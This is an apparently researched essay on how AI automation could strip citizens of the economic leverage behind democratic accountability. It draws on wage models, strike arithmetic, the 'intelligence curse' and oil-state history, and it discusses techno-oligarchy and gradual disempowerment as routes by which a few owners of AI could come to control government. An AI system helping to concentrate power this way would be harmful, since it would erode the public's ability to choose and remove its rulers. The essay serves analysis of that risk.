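# Democracy after citizens lose economic leverage to AI: the risk of techno-oligarchy and the case for better-informed voters

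## What economic leverage is and why democracy may depend on it

Economic leverage is the power to win concessions by withholding something that others need, such as labour or taxes. For example, if a restaurant cook is refused a raise on a Friday afternoon and walks out, the owner loses the weekend's takings. The owner therefore has a reason to negotiate apart from kindness or employment law. The cook's leverage depends on how hard a replacement is to find. If the owner could buy a machine that cooked as well for less money, the owner would be better off letting the cook leave.

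People have this kind of leverage over governments as well as employers, because governments depend on the public for taxes, soldiers and clerks. Some historians and political scientists hold that this dependence is partly why governments became accountable to the public. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) conclude from this that if AI systems came to do most of the work, rulers and owners would need ordinary people much less, and the public might lose some of its influence over them even if it kept the right to vote.

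Democratic control here means citizens' ability to choose, direct and remove those who govern them. It is only part of what people mean by democracy. In *The Emergence of Citizenship in France and Elsewhere* (1995), the historical sociologist Charles Tilly rated states on four scales: how much of the population counts as citizens, how equal those citizens are, how far the government must consult them and abide by their answer, and how well they are protected from arbitrary acts of the state. In Tilly's terms, a state with full marks on the first two scales and zero on the other two is a populist dictatorship. A rich automated society could become one if it gave everyone citizenship and the same generous allowance but did not consult them on how they were governed.

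A democracy can also become politically fragile well before it loses its elections, meaning that its institutions still work but have little to protect them against a shock or an attempt to dismantle them. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on automation and democracy, cites a finding by Boese and colleagues that of democracies that begin sliding towards autocracy, only a fifth avert breakdown. Boese and colleagues also found that economic development makes a slide less likely to start but gives no protection after that. An AI boom might therefore make a democracy look sound without helping it much in a crisis.

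Techno-oligarchy is rule, formal or in effect, by the few who own or control the most important technology, here AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei describes wealth so concentrated that a small group controls government policy through influence, while citizens without economic leverage have no say. This would not require a coup. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, so he could belong to that group himself.

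### Explicit control and the pull of being needed

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that citizens steer large institutions in two ways. They do so explicitly when they vote, go to court or choose what to buy, and implicitly, often without intending to, because states and economies depend on human work and thought. A government that wants a productive economy has a reason to keep its people educated and reasonably healthy, whoever wins elections. Shops stock the coffee people like because those people have wages to spend, and they have wages because somebody needs their work.

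Strikes involve both explicit and implicit control. Kulveit and colleagues count them as explicit because strikers know what they are doing and why, but a strike has force only because the employer needs the work, which is a form of implicit control. Votes may depend on implicit control in a similar way. If so, the two kinds of control are not independent safeguards, and a society that loses one should expect trouble with the other.

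Kulveit and colleagues use the term "gradual disempowerment" for the loss of human influence as institutions stop depending on human participation. It requires no AI rebellion or conspiracy. A firm that insists on human decisions loses ground to a rival that hands them to faster, cheaper AI, and governments that rely on human soldiers and administrators fear falling behind those that do not. Each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it. But as these replacements add up, institutions have less reason to look after people, and the firms that profit can spend some of their growing wealth on shaping law and opinion in favour of further replacement.

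People might well get richer while this happens. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for the case where living standards hold or rise but humans make a smaller share of decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks prosperous on paper. On this account, redistribution does not obviously solve the problem, because once citizens live on income from the state and no longer fund it, the state has gained economic leverage over them.

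The thesis rests on mechanisms and analogies because no society has ever run without human labour, so nobody has seen what happens to elections when people are no longer needed. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that the implicit pressure on states may matter more than the explicit kind. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, responds briefly to such worries by saying that humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That is reasonable as a statement about law, but it answers the worry only if officials still respect those powers when they no longer need the people who hold them.

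### What rulers and owners need from citizens

Labour is the largest source of citizens' economic leverage. Kulveit and colleagues estimate that payments for work have made up roughly 60 per cent of US output for over a century; economists call this fraction the labour share. If it shrank a great deal, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), most income would come from capital and land unless governments redistributed it, and people who owned neither would find it ever harder to regain influence through hard work. Strikes would also become less effective, and so would the threat to resign and join a competitor, as von Knebel argues in *When We Are No Longer Needed* (2025). The essay concedes, however, that some earlier technologies made workers more productive and increased their bargaining power.

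Taxes give a government a stake in its citizens' earnings. A state funded by AI profits would have a smaller stake. This is the central idea of Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse", a hypothesis that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) compares with the older "resource curse" of oil-rich states.

Rulers also need people to carry out their orders. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats the communities they come from risks losing their loyalty. Officials have less visible discretion because they interpret the rules they apply. AI that did these jobs and obeyed its instructions would remove one way an order can fail.

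The state's need for voluntary compliance is the easiest to overlook. A state could not afford to force every taxpayer to pay, so it relies on most of them paying without resistance. In *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, the political scientist Margaret Levi (2019) calls compliance "quasi-voluntary" when the law requires it but people go along out of confidence in the government and a sense of obligation. Levi uses "contingent consent" for cases where people may refuse what the government asks, such as volunteering for a war. Both depend on the government keeping its promises, following fair procedures and being able to punish those who shirk.

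Canada in the two world wars shows what happens when people judge that the government has not met those conditions. English-speaking Canadians volunteered in high numbers, while French-speaking Canadians resisted. French speakers believed that the federal government had broken its promises on bilingual education and that the constitution allowed conscription only if an enemy invaded Canada. They also expected to receive orders in English, which some of them did not speak. Their refusal gave them leverage because the army needed them.

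People also use leverage on behalf of others. Levi describes dockworkers who refused to load ships in protest at Japan's invasion of Manchuria in the 1930s and at South African apartheid in the 1980s. They risked their pay, their jobs and sometimes jail for people they would never meet. Their leverage depended on their position, since a few dockworkers can hold up a ship by refusing to load it, but the same number of sympathetic citizens with no role in the port cannot.

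### How industry, taxes and armies may have widened the vote

Rulers gave ordinary people political rights at about the time they began to need large numbers of them, which is the historical case for taking leverage seriously. In Tilly's account, as European armies and navies grew after about 1750, hiring foreign mercenaries became less attractive, so rulers drew troops from their own populations and raised new taxes to pay them. People resisted by complying slowly or revolting openly. Rulers responded with repression and persuasion, but also with bargains. These bargains produced citizenship, a set of rights and duties that rulers and citizens could enforce against each other.

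France is the clearest case. Until 1792 the revolutionary regime distinguished "active" citizens, who were men of some wealth and could vote, from "passive" citizens, who could not. The constitutional changes of that autumn dropped the distinction, largely on the ground that men liable for military service should help elect the government for which they risked their lives. Wage-earners without property gained the vote, though servants did not. The exchange worked badly at first. When the Republic called for a large levy of troops in March 1793, much of western and southern France resisted, and the Vendée region rose in a major revolt.

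In Tilly's account, binding consultation of citizens also depends partly on the state taxing its own population extensively and giving it representation in setting those taxes, rather than drawing its revenue directly from exports. Industry added another kind of dependence. Von Knebel notes that factory owners needed workers with some schooling, and that suppressing workers became more expensive once they had formed unions.

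Tilly qualified this argument, noting that Mussolini, Hitler, Franco and Salazar all emphasized the bonds of citizenship, yet none of them ran a democracy. Mass armies and factories can coexist with dictatorship. At most, the history could show that rulers' need for the public made democracy possible where it had previously been impossible, and perhaps made it more likely.

Scholars disagree about which kind of need mattered, and some doubt that need was the main cause. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, in *Martial Origins of Democracy*, find that conscription made countries more likely to extend the suffrage, but only during wars. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, find that European reforms between 1820 and 1938 fit the threat-of-revolution explanation well, with some sign that war also triggered them. Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, likewise concludes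 from worldwide data that the poorer classes fought their way into representative institutions. An earlier version of Aidt and Jensen's paper (2011) gave little support to modernization theory, which credits economic development. That counts against the idea that industry brings the vote simply by making countries richer, but industry may still have helped by putting workers in a position to threaten revolution.

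Two objections are more serious. Boucoyannis challenges the bargaining account with cases in which representative institutions failed where rulers were weak and the groups bargaining with them were strong. If that is right, leverage over a weak state may produce deadlock or fragmentation rather than an effective parliament. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by Mistake*, examined every democratization since 1800 and found that theories in which rulers deliberately share power, whether to avoid revolution or to motivate soldiers, help to explain at most about a third of the cases. In more than two-thirds, the evidence suggests that rulers were trying to prevent democracy and brought it about by mistake.

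Treisman's result is evidence against the simple account in which farsighted elites grant the vote in exchange for cooperation. It is weaker evidence against the claim that leverage matters. A ruler's mistake leads to democracy only if somebody can exploit it, and Treisman describes the mistakes as triggering factors that were already latent. Those factors could well include an organized workforce or a discontented army. The count of cases cannot settle that, because it classifies how rulers lost control and does not measure how much they needed the people who replaced them.

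### Why democracies arose and why they lasted

Most of this evidence concerns how people got the vote, not whether they would keep it if AI took away their economic leverage. Von Knebel's 2026 review is useful because it treats the two questions separately.

The review sorts explanations for why democracies arose into three groups. The first links economic growth to equality. When the gap between rich and poor narrows, the rich have less to fear from voters who might tax them. It also helps if wealth can move abroad, since that limits how heavily any government can tax it. Oil wells cannot move, which is one proposed reason why Gulf monarchies grew rich without democratizing. The second group concerns security. Here the review emphasizes foreign enemies, noting that most European laws on universal suffrage were passed around the time of major wars. The third concerns the value of educated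 workers. The review identifies a gap in this explanation: mass schooling takes decades to produce benefits and spreads them widely, so it is unclear why any single factory owner would have pushed for it.

The review also doubts that fear of revolt drove the rise of democracy, but its case is weak. Its main evidence is that countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Private gun ownership is a poor measure of the danger of revolution, which may lie more in strikes, mutinies and crowds. The review also covers only transitions that rulers led or helped along, which leaves out revolutions. Yet it quotes Earl Grey's reported explanation that electoral reform in Britain was meant "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Aidt and Jensen's statistical evidence also supports that explanation.

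Explanations for why democracies lasted concern how well they perform. Von Knebel cites an estimate by Acemoglu and colleagues that countries gain about 20 per cent in income per head after they democratize, though studies conflict on whether democracies are more innovative. Democracies also have a good record in war, perhaps because they choose their wars more carefully. And they have handled information better than centralized regimes such as the Soviet Union, whose planners could not process enough of it. Von Knebel considers this last advantage the most likely to disappear, since AI could let an autocrat process vast amounts of information centrally.

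A democracy whose citizens had lost their bargaining power might still survive because it governed better than its rivals, or through habit and law. Many democracies have ended conscription without taking the vote away from anyone, so the vote can outlast at least one of the original reasons for extending it. But those democracies still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers. No democracy has yet lost every kind of dependence on its citizens at once, and von Knebel acknowledges that the record is short and full of confounding factors.

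### Two arguments about what AI will do

Kulveit and colleagues, von Knebel, Drago and Laine, and Amodei all argue in some form that citizens who lose economic leverage also lose political control. The extreme case is full automation, in which machines can do every task as well as people and more cheaply. Rulers and owners would then no longer depend on the public for income, production or force. If they shared power, voters could still tax and dismiss them, and they would get little in return. Elections might continue for years as a formality, or until someone found them inconvenient. Amodei writes that "the implicit social contract of democracy may stop working." The argument holds only if rulers' and owners' dependence on the public has been sustaining democracy all along, and nothing else is strong enough to replace it.

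The opposing argument, made mainly by the researcher Carl Shulman and the political scientist Andrew Hall, is that better-informed voters gain control. Many voters now judge a government by whether life got better or worse under it, which is called retrospective voting, and they often cannot tell bad policy from bad luck. Suppose a city council cancels its flood defences to fund a tax cut. Residents notice the tax cut at once and the missing defences perhaps ten years later, when other councillors hold office. Before the next election, an AI forecaster, a system that gives probabilities for future events and can be scored on their accuracy, could estimate the flood risk. An AI adviser, which a citizen consults about what is true or what to do, could explain what that risk meant for a particular street. Councillors who expected voters to know all this would have a reason to build the defences.

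The leverage argument is about the power to compel, while the information argument is about knowing what to demand, and a person can have either without the other. Dockworkers could stop a ship whether or not they had picked the right cause, and the unions Levi studied debated at length which causes deserved it. The subject of an oil monarchy with a superb AI adviser might know exactly which policy to ask for but have no way to insist on it. Better advice therefore doesn't directly replace lost leverage. Elections need both, because well-informed voters can identify a bad government and vote against it, but something still has to make that government give up power if it loses.

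## How AI could weaken workers' bargaining power

### How withholding work wins concessions

A strike works by making it cheaper for the employer to give in than to hold out. Suppose a bakery has $10,000 a day left after paying for ingredients and rent, and $3,000 of that goes to its bakers. If the bakers strike and nobody else can run the ovens, the owner loses $7,000 a day, and a raise of a few hundred dollars looks cheap. If agency staff can bake nine-tenths as much for the same pay, the strike costs the owner only $1,000 a day, and the owner can afford to wait even though the bakers are just as skilled and united.

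The bakers lose their pay while they are on strike, so each side is also guessing how long the other can last. A single worker's threat to quit works in much the same way, but only if another employer would hire them. If a machine could do a baker's job, rival bakeries would buy it too, and the baker would have nowhere better to go.

The machine can limit pay even in a bakery that has never used one. Once the owner and the workers both know that it could do the work for $3,500 a day, that figure becomes a rough ceiling on pay, because any higher demand gives the owner a reason to order the machine.

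### When wages rise and when they collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens to wages as machines become able to do more work. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can perform every task people can. The model divides work into very small tasks and ranks them by complexity, meaning roughly how much computing power a machine needs to do them. At any time, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, while people can do tasks above and below it. That level rises as computing improves. The economy needs all the tasks, so a shortage of any one limits what the rest can produce.

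Automating more tasks affects wages in two ways. Using plentiful machinery in place of scarce labour increases output, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. It also crowds the same number of workers into fewer tasks, which pushes wages down. At first the gain in output outweighs the crowding and wages rise, but later wages fall as the crowding becomes the larger effect.

Wages can fall well before machines can do everything. In Korinek and Suh's model, labour stops being scarce once the share of tasks that machines can do reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital, such as machinery, and L is the amount of labour. With equal amounts of each, that happens when machines can do half of all tasks. With ten times as much capital as labour, it happens at about 91 per cent. From then on, employers can use either people or machines for some tasks, so a worker earns no more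 than a machine doing the same work. In that second case, wages start to fall when machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks, and have dropped by about 85 per cent by the time machines can do 91 per cent. Workers in such an economy could see their pay rise for years and then lose most of it while nearly a tenth of tasks still needed a person.

Investment pushes wages up, because more machinery makes labour scarce again. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to the accumulation of capital. Korinek and Suh simulate the two under four sets of assumptions.

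| Scenario | Tasks that machines become able to do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, with some always left | Keep rising, while output grows about 2 per cent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All of them within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | All of them within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
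| Bout of automation | Many within a few years, with a long tail of hard tasks left over | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

"Collapse" means that the wage falls to what a machine would earn for the same work. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, that is about 64 per cent below the initial wage. Meanwhile, output in the baseline AGI scenario eventually grows 18 per cent a year. Nearly all of that growth goes to capital, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

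The effect on wages depends on whether some tasks will always be too complex for machines. If such tasks never run out, the same starting values imply that wages keep rising unless machines take over the remaining human work at more than about 18 per cent a year. The rate in the business-as-usual scenario is far lower, at 1 per cent. But nobody knows whether such tasks will run out, and Korinek and Suh point out that the human brain has finite computing power, which is a reason to expect a limit to how complex the tasks people do can be.

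Some of Korinek and Suh's extensions to their model make the outlook for wages worse, and others make it better. If a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, earns a tenth of output, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after about 25. But if AI also speeds up research, technology may improve fast enough to lift wages again after a collapse. Wages could also keep growing if people reserved enough jobs, such as judge or priest, for other people. According to Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, the economist Daniel Susskind makes a similar point about teachers and psychologists but accepts that these preferences could change as AI improves. A government could also keep wages growing by holding automation back, but in the simulation the economy eventually loses almost all the output it could have had.

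### Why pay and leverage can come apart

Korinek and Suh's model has no unions or strikes in it, and low pay is not the same thing as weak leverage. In a competitive market the wage reflects what one more worker adds to output, whereas a strike takes away many workers at once. A standard formula for production makes the difference visible:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. The number a sets capital's weight in production, and r sets how easily capital can replace labour. Replacement is easy when r is close to 1 and hard when r is negative.

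Let K and L both equal 1, so output is also 1, and let a be 0.9. Workers then earn 10 per cent of output whatever the value of r. If nine in ten workers go on strike, L falls to 0.1.

- If labour is easy to replace (r = 0.5), output falls to [0.9 + 0.1 × 0.316]², which is 0.87. The strike costs about 13 per cent of output.
- If labour is hard to replace (r = −1), output falls to 1/(0.9 + 0.1 × 10), which is 0.53. The strike costs about 47 per cent of output.

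The owners' losses differ even more, because owners stop paying the strikers. If the remaining workers' pay stays the same, the owners lose about 5 per cent of their income when labour is easy to replace and about 43 per cent when it is hard to replace. Many owners could withstand a 5 per cent loss for months.

A fall in labour's share of income would weaken strikers, but much less if employers could not easily replace them. If workers earned 60 per cent of output instead of 10, the same strike would cut output by 65 per cent if strikers were easy to replace and by 84 per cent if they were hard to replace.

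In Korinek and Suh's model of an economy with ten times as much capital as labour, wages collapse when machines can do 91 per cent of tasks, leaving workers with one-eleventh of output. Their equations imply that if nine in ten workers struck at that point, output would fall by about 82 per cent, because the unfinished human tasks would hold up everything else. Once machines can do every task, the same strike would reduce output by only about 8 per cent, even though workers would still earn one-eleventh of output with the same amount of capital.

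Workers earn so little at 91 per cent because there are too many of them for the remaining tasks. This surplus would also make the strike hard to organize, since the union would have to keep out everyone who could replace the strikers. A small group with a rare skill would find it much easier to organize a strike.

### Whether indispensable workers would protect everyone else

A few people in essential jobs could therefore keep leverage that the average worker had lost. How much this helped anyone else would depend on what those few used it for.

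Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, considers two cases. Under "quasi-automation", AI replaces everyone except very highly skilled workers, who gain along with the owners of capital while all other workers lose. Under full automation, the highly skilled lose too, and only the owners of capital gain, however many or few they are. Boix thought quasi-automation more likely, citing earlier research that rated low-wage jobs as the most exposed to computers. That ranking now looks doubtful. Korinek and Suh wrote in 2024 that AI might automate many cognitive jobs relatively soon, including non-routine ones. They expected robots to affect manual work similarly. If robots lag behind, though, electricians might remain indispensable longer than lawyers.

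The number of workers with bargaining power would probably fall each year. In a version of Korinek and Suh's model where workers differ in skill, each worker loses scarcity value once machines can do the most complex task that worker can. If there are always more complex tasks that machines can't yet do, a shrinking group at the top earns more and more, while almost everyone else's pay falls to the cost of having a machine do the same work.

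It would also cost employers little to satisfy such a group. If the indispensable workers earn 5 per cent of a firm's wage bill, doubling their pay adds 5 per cent to the bill, while doubling everybody's pay adds 100 per cent. The firm would much rather meet these workers' demands for themselves than their demands for everyone, and they might well accept. Boix expects something similar in politics, where AI firms that hire only a fraction of the labour force may resist paying for public health and education programmes that are of little use to them.

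Workers sometimes act in solidarity with others, as dockworkers did when they refused to load ships for Japan and South Africa. Skilled workers who expect machines to reach their jobs next also have a selfish reason to help other workers. But they would need organizations to do this, and those have become weaker. By Boix's figures, about a third of American workers belonged to unions just after the Second World War, compared with around 10 per cent by 2021. The share in France was also around 10 per cent.

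This kind of protection would help workers in poorer countries even less. Many countries industrialized by offering foreign companies cheap labour. Boix argues that if a factory needs hardly any unskilled workers, a company may as well build it near its customers in rich countries and save on transport. A garment worker could then lose leverage even if no local employer automated, and the engineers who still had leverage would be on another continent.

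In two recent American strikes, workers used their leverage to seek limits on automation or AI while they still had it. In 2024 dockworkers demanded a total ban on the automation of gates, cranes and lorries. Dorrell reports that they did not get the ban but won protections against the introduction of fully automated equipment. In 2023 Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in scriptwriting after nearly five months on strike. Under their contract, studios may not treat AI-generated content as "source material".

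These concessions limit how far employers can go in making the workers replaceable. But employers agreed to them when they still needed dockworkers and screenwriters. If the machines are much better by the time the contracts expire, the unions will have less leverage to keep the same clauses.

### The labour market in late 2026

American employment figures show no mass replacement of workers so far. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) gives an unemployment rate of 4.0 per cent, which is low, although payrolls fell by 6,000 when economists had expected a rise of 86,000. Unemployment fell partly because the labour force shrank by 178,000 that month.

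AI may have contributed to the weak hiring, but there are other explanations. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) points to high interest rates and inflation. With almost no net immigration, the economist Dean Baker told Xinhua, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising. AI spending has also created some work, helping manufacturing add 13,000 jobs in November, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026).

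Economists also disagree about whether the November report was bad news. Rainey quotes Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who called it "awesomely strong" because the economy is at or near full employment and employers can find few unemployed people to hire. If so, workers should be hard to replace and in a good position to ask for higher pay. But there is little sign of this in their pay, since hourly wages rose 3 per cent over the year while prices rose 3.7 per cent.

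Labour's share of output looks more worrying. It was 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The series covers businesses outside farming, so this figure is not comparable with the 60 per cent that Kulveit and colleagues give for the whole economy. In the same quarter, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent while total hours did not change, as one would expect if AI let firms produce more with the same staff. But that is only one quarter, and over the full year output per hour grew 2.4 per cent, close to its average of 2.2 per cent since 1947.

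Labour's share of US national income was falling long before today's AI. Boix cites research in which it fell from about 64 per cent in the postwar decades to 58 per cent. Between 1975 and 2016, American productivity doubled while median earnings stayed flat. Any effect of AI comes on top of that older decline, and nobody can separate the two by looking only at the overall share.

Counts of layoffs that firms attribute to AI depend on what firms choose to announce, even though they seem like more direct evidence. A company with falling sales may prefer to describe its cuts as modernization. Another may use AI to replace workers who leave, without announcing it.

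All these figures measure jobs and pay, but leverage depends on what would happen if people stopped working. A translator who now corrects machine drafts may have the same job title and salary as before, so the statistics would show no change, yet the agency might be able to manage without that translator for a month. As the strike example shows, even labour's share can be identical in two economies where workers have very different power. A better measure would be how much output firms lose during strikes, and whether that loss is shrinking in the occupations where AI is most capable.

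### Whether the change will be slow or fast

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but to transform society slowly, because they think people and organizations will set the pace. For example, AI may well speed up the discovery of new drugs, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. That 2026 result may not hold for long, but the argument that people and organizations will set the pace does not depend on it. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts AI in the same class as electricity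 and the internet.

If they are right, the coming years should look more like Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, because investment would have time to keep up with automation. But if machines eventually became able to do everything, a slow pace would only delay the collapse.

The main argument for fast change is that if AI can do research, including research on AI, each advance speeds up the next. Korinek and Suh show that growth in their model accelerates without limit once machines can do enough of both research and production, though they think scarce resources would eventually slow it. They base the date in their five-year scenario on AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. Dorrell describes forecasts of 20 to 30 per cent annual economic growth.

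Competition could also remove some of the bottlenecks. An old insurance company may take a decade to reorganize around AI, but a new one can start with almost no staff and undercut it. Clinical trials are also an unusually strict bottleneck, and no comparable rule stops a company from using AI to write software or answer customers. The most likely outcome may therefore be that workers in some occupations lose their bargaining power years before workers in others notice any change.

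Slow adoption also protects workers less than it seems to. Their leverage can start to weaken as soon as employers can credibly threaten to replace them, which may be long before employers do so. Some of the barriers to adoption also result from leverage. Kapoor and colleagues mention professional norms and political pushback, and the dockworkers' contract is another example. Such barriers last only while somebody has the power to defend them. If workers lose that power, adoption could speed up when they are least able to resist it.

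## What changes when a state no longer lives on its citizens' taxes

Governments lose money too when machines replace workers. If a translation agency replaces 40 translators with software, the treasury stops collecting their income tax and social security contributions. It then has to replace that revenue, perhaps by taxing the profits of the agency or the software company. A government that raised enough this way would no longer have a financial reason to want the translators back in well-paid work, and it might do less for their schools and health and give less weight to their opinions. Nobody has yet seen this happen with AI, but several governments have relied on oil revenue for decades, and researchers have studied the results.

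### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies look after people because people bring in money, as taxes or profits, and can affect whether leaders stay in power, by voting or threatening revolt. Schools, roads, courts and safety nets raise what citizens earn, and therefore what the state collects. Silicon Valley companies offered free meals and laundry because programmers made money for them and could leave for a competitor.

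Suppose a training course costs the government $10,000 and raises a worker's pay by $2,000 a year for 30 years. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, the government gets back $600 a year, or $18,000 in all, so it has a financial reason to offer the course even if nobody in government cares about the worker. If AI then does that job for less than the worker could live on, the worker never earns the extra pay and the government loses its $10,000. It might still offer the course because voters like it, but spending the same $10,000 on power lines for a data centre would bring in revenue.

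Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse" is the loss of this incentive once states and firms earn their money from AI. They model it on the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. The worst cases are often rentier states, which get their money mainly from rents such as oil income rather than from taxing their people's work. Drago and Laine also address the objection that people will always want humans to do some jobs, such as teaching. They reply that parents may well want human teachers, but that nobody will have an incentive to fund the schools.

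Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. An oil state still needs engineers to run the wells, soldiers to guard them and clerks to count the money, but AI and robots could eventually do all those jobs. Oil can also run out, which gives rulers a long-term reason to develop other industries and train people to work in them. Drago and Laine are not surprised that Saudi Arabia has tried to reform its treatment of women while diversifying its economy. AI would not run out, so a state living on it would have less reason to diversify.

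The comparison with an inexhaustible oil well overstates how easily AI companies can profit, though. An AI model loses much of its commercial value when a competitor releases a better or cheaper one, so its owner has to keep spending to earn anything. If competition stays fierce, much of the gain will go to customers through lower prices rather than into profits that a state can tax. The government would then have to raise revenue from land, energy or sales. That might change which businesses the government courted, but it would not make the government need workers again.

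People do not lose their power over who governs as soon as they lose their taxable earnings. A democratic government would still have to win elections, and Drago and Laine conclude that democracy is probably necessary for breaking the intelligence curse. Citizens would then rely heavily on the vote, which may itself depend on their economic leverage.

### How much revenue comes from work

Rich democracies currently raise far more from people than from company profits. In the US federal budget for 2024, individual income tax brought in roughly half of revenue, payroll taxes about a third, and corporate income tax about a tenth. In Britain, income tax and National Insurance contributions together make up about two-fifths of government receipts, and corporation tax a little under a tenth. Across members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, corporate taxes averaged 11.5 per cent of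 revenue in 2022, according to *The Intelligence Curse*.

None of these categories exactly measures tax revenue from work. Income tax also falls on dividends and rents, so the American and British figures for people's earnings are somewhat too high. But people also pay sales taxes, mostly out of wages, and those count as neither income nor payroll tax.

Drago and Laine suggest watching for the point where rich countries' budgets start to resemble those of resource states. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo. If a government collects $100 billion, including $11.5 billion from companies, its company taxes would have to more than triple, to $38 billion, to reach Norway's 30 per cent while other revenue stayed the same. If other revenue halved, $19 billion would be enough.

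Both governments would get 30 per cent of their revenue from companies, but the first would have $126 billion to spend and could afford to be generous, while the second would have $63 billion and many people newly out of work. That share alone is therefore a poor guide to how citizens will fare, as Norway's place among the warning examples also shows.

Current tax rules may also speed up the shift. Kulveit and colleagues note that human labour is subject to income tax and social security contributions, while AI systems face few equivalent costs. An employer who replaces a worker with software can therefore save the payroll tax as well as the wage, which is one argument for new taxes on AI.

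### Generosity and neglect in oil states

Scholars have made opposite predictions about what rulers do with money they don't raise through taxes. According to rentier-state theory, which grew out of studies of the Middle East, rulers buy the population off with health care, schooling and other benefits, so that few people demand a say in government. In formal models of resource-rich states, rulers neglect their citizens instead. A ruler who can rely on oil revenue gains little from a healthy and skilled workforce, and educated people are better at organizing opposition.

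*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) points out that some states living on resource income have provided for their citizens and others have neglected them. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received just over $8,000 per person per year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocrat for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109, still above the sub-Saharan African average of 89. Infant mortality normally counts only deaths in the first year of life, so if the labels are exact, using the same measure for both countries would show an even wider gap.

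Oman's history fits both predictions within a few years. When oil was discovered in the mid-1960s, Sultan Said refused to share the proceeds. The 1968 budget gave 75 per cent of spending to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education. Said thought schools bred rebels, and told British diplomats: "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." In July 1970 his son Qaboos deposed him with British backing, partly because Qaboos and the British feared a revolution if the country did not develop. Oman had 3 schools that year and 68 by 1973. Growing oil revenue paid for them, but revenue had also been growing under Said, so it alone cannot explain why Qaboos built schools and Said did not.

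Omanis gained schools and clinics, but not the power to choose their government. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers under threat prefer this arrangement to political reform because oil lets them pay for welfare with little loss to themselves while keeping control of policy. The arrangement resembles one of the more comfortable forecasts for an automated economy, in which everybody has enough but few people have any say. Welfare of this kind is an enormous improvement for someone whose child would otherwise have died, but it leaves the next generation dependent on a future ruler making the same calculation as Qaboos.

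Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy. Its sovereign wealth fund, which invests the state's oil income, is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. Steinar Holden, a Norwegian economist whom Drago and Laine quote, doubts that other countries can easily copy this. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905. Its courts and civil service worked well, there was little corruption, and journalists monitored the government.

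Norway may have escaped the resource curse partly because its state never stopped needing a productive population. Drago and Laine credit good governance alone, but by their own figures about 30 per cent of state revenue comes from oil, so about 70 per cent comes from elsewhere. Norway shows that strong institutions can handle a very large windfall while citizens keep much of their economic leverage, but not whether the same institutions would hold if that leverage disappeared.

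### Whether oil keeps countries undemocratic

Three countries are too few to show what oil does in general. The political scientist Michael Ross argued in 2001 that oil hinders democracy, and many later studies found that oil-rich autocracies were less likely to become democratic. But it is hard to tell whether oil is the cause, because Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many other ways. Autocracy may also make a country more dependent on oil, because a repressive government may scare off other industries.

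To get around this, Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compiled data going back to 1800 and used statistical models that account for each country's permanent characteristics. In effect, these models compare Venezuela after an oil boom with Venezuela before it, rather than with Denmark. They found no evidence that resource wealth made countries less democratic.

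In their 2014 reply, Andersen and Ross argue that an average over two centuries hides a change in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies ran much of the world's oil industry and kept a large part of the profit. Governments in the producing countries then took control of the industry, and Andersen and Ross find that oil became an obstacle to democracy only after that. If they are right, the effect depends on whether the money reaches the state. An AI boom whose profits stayed with the companies would not create a rentier state, although it might create very powerful companies.

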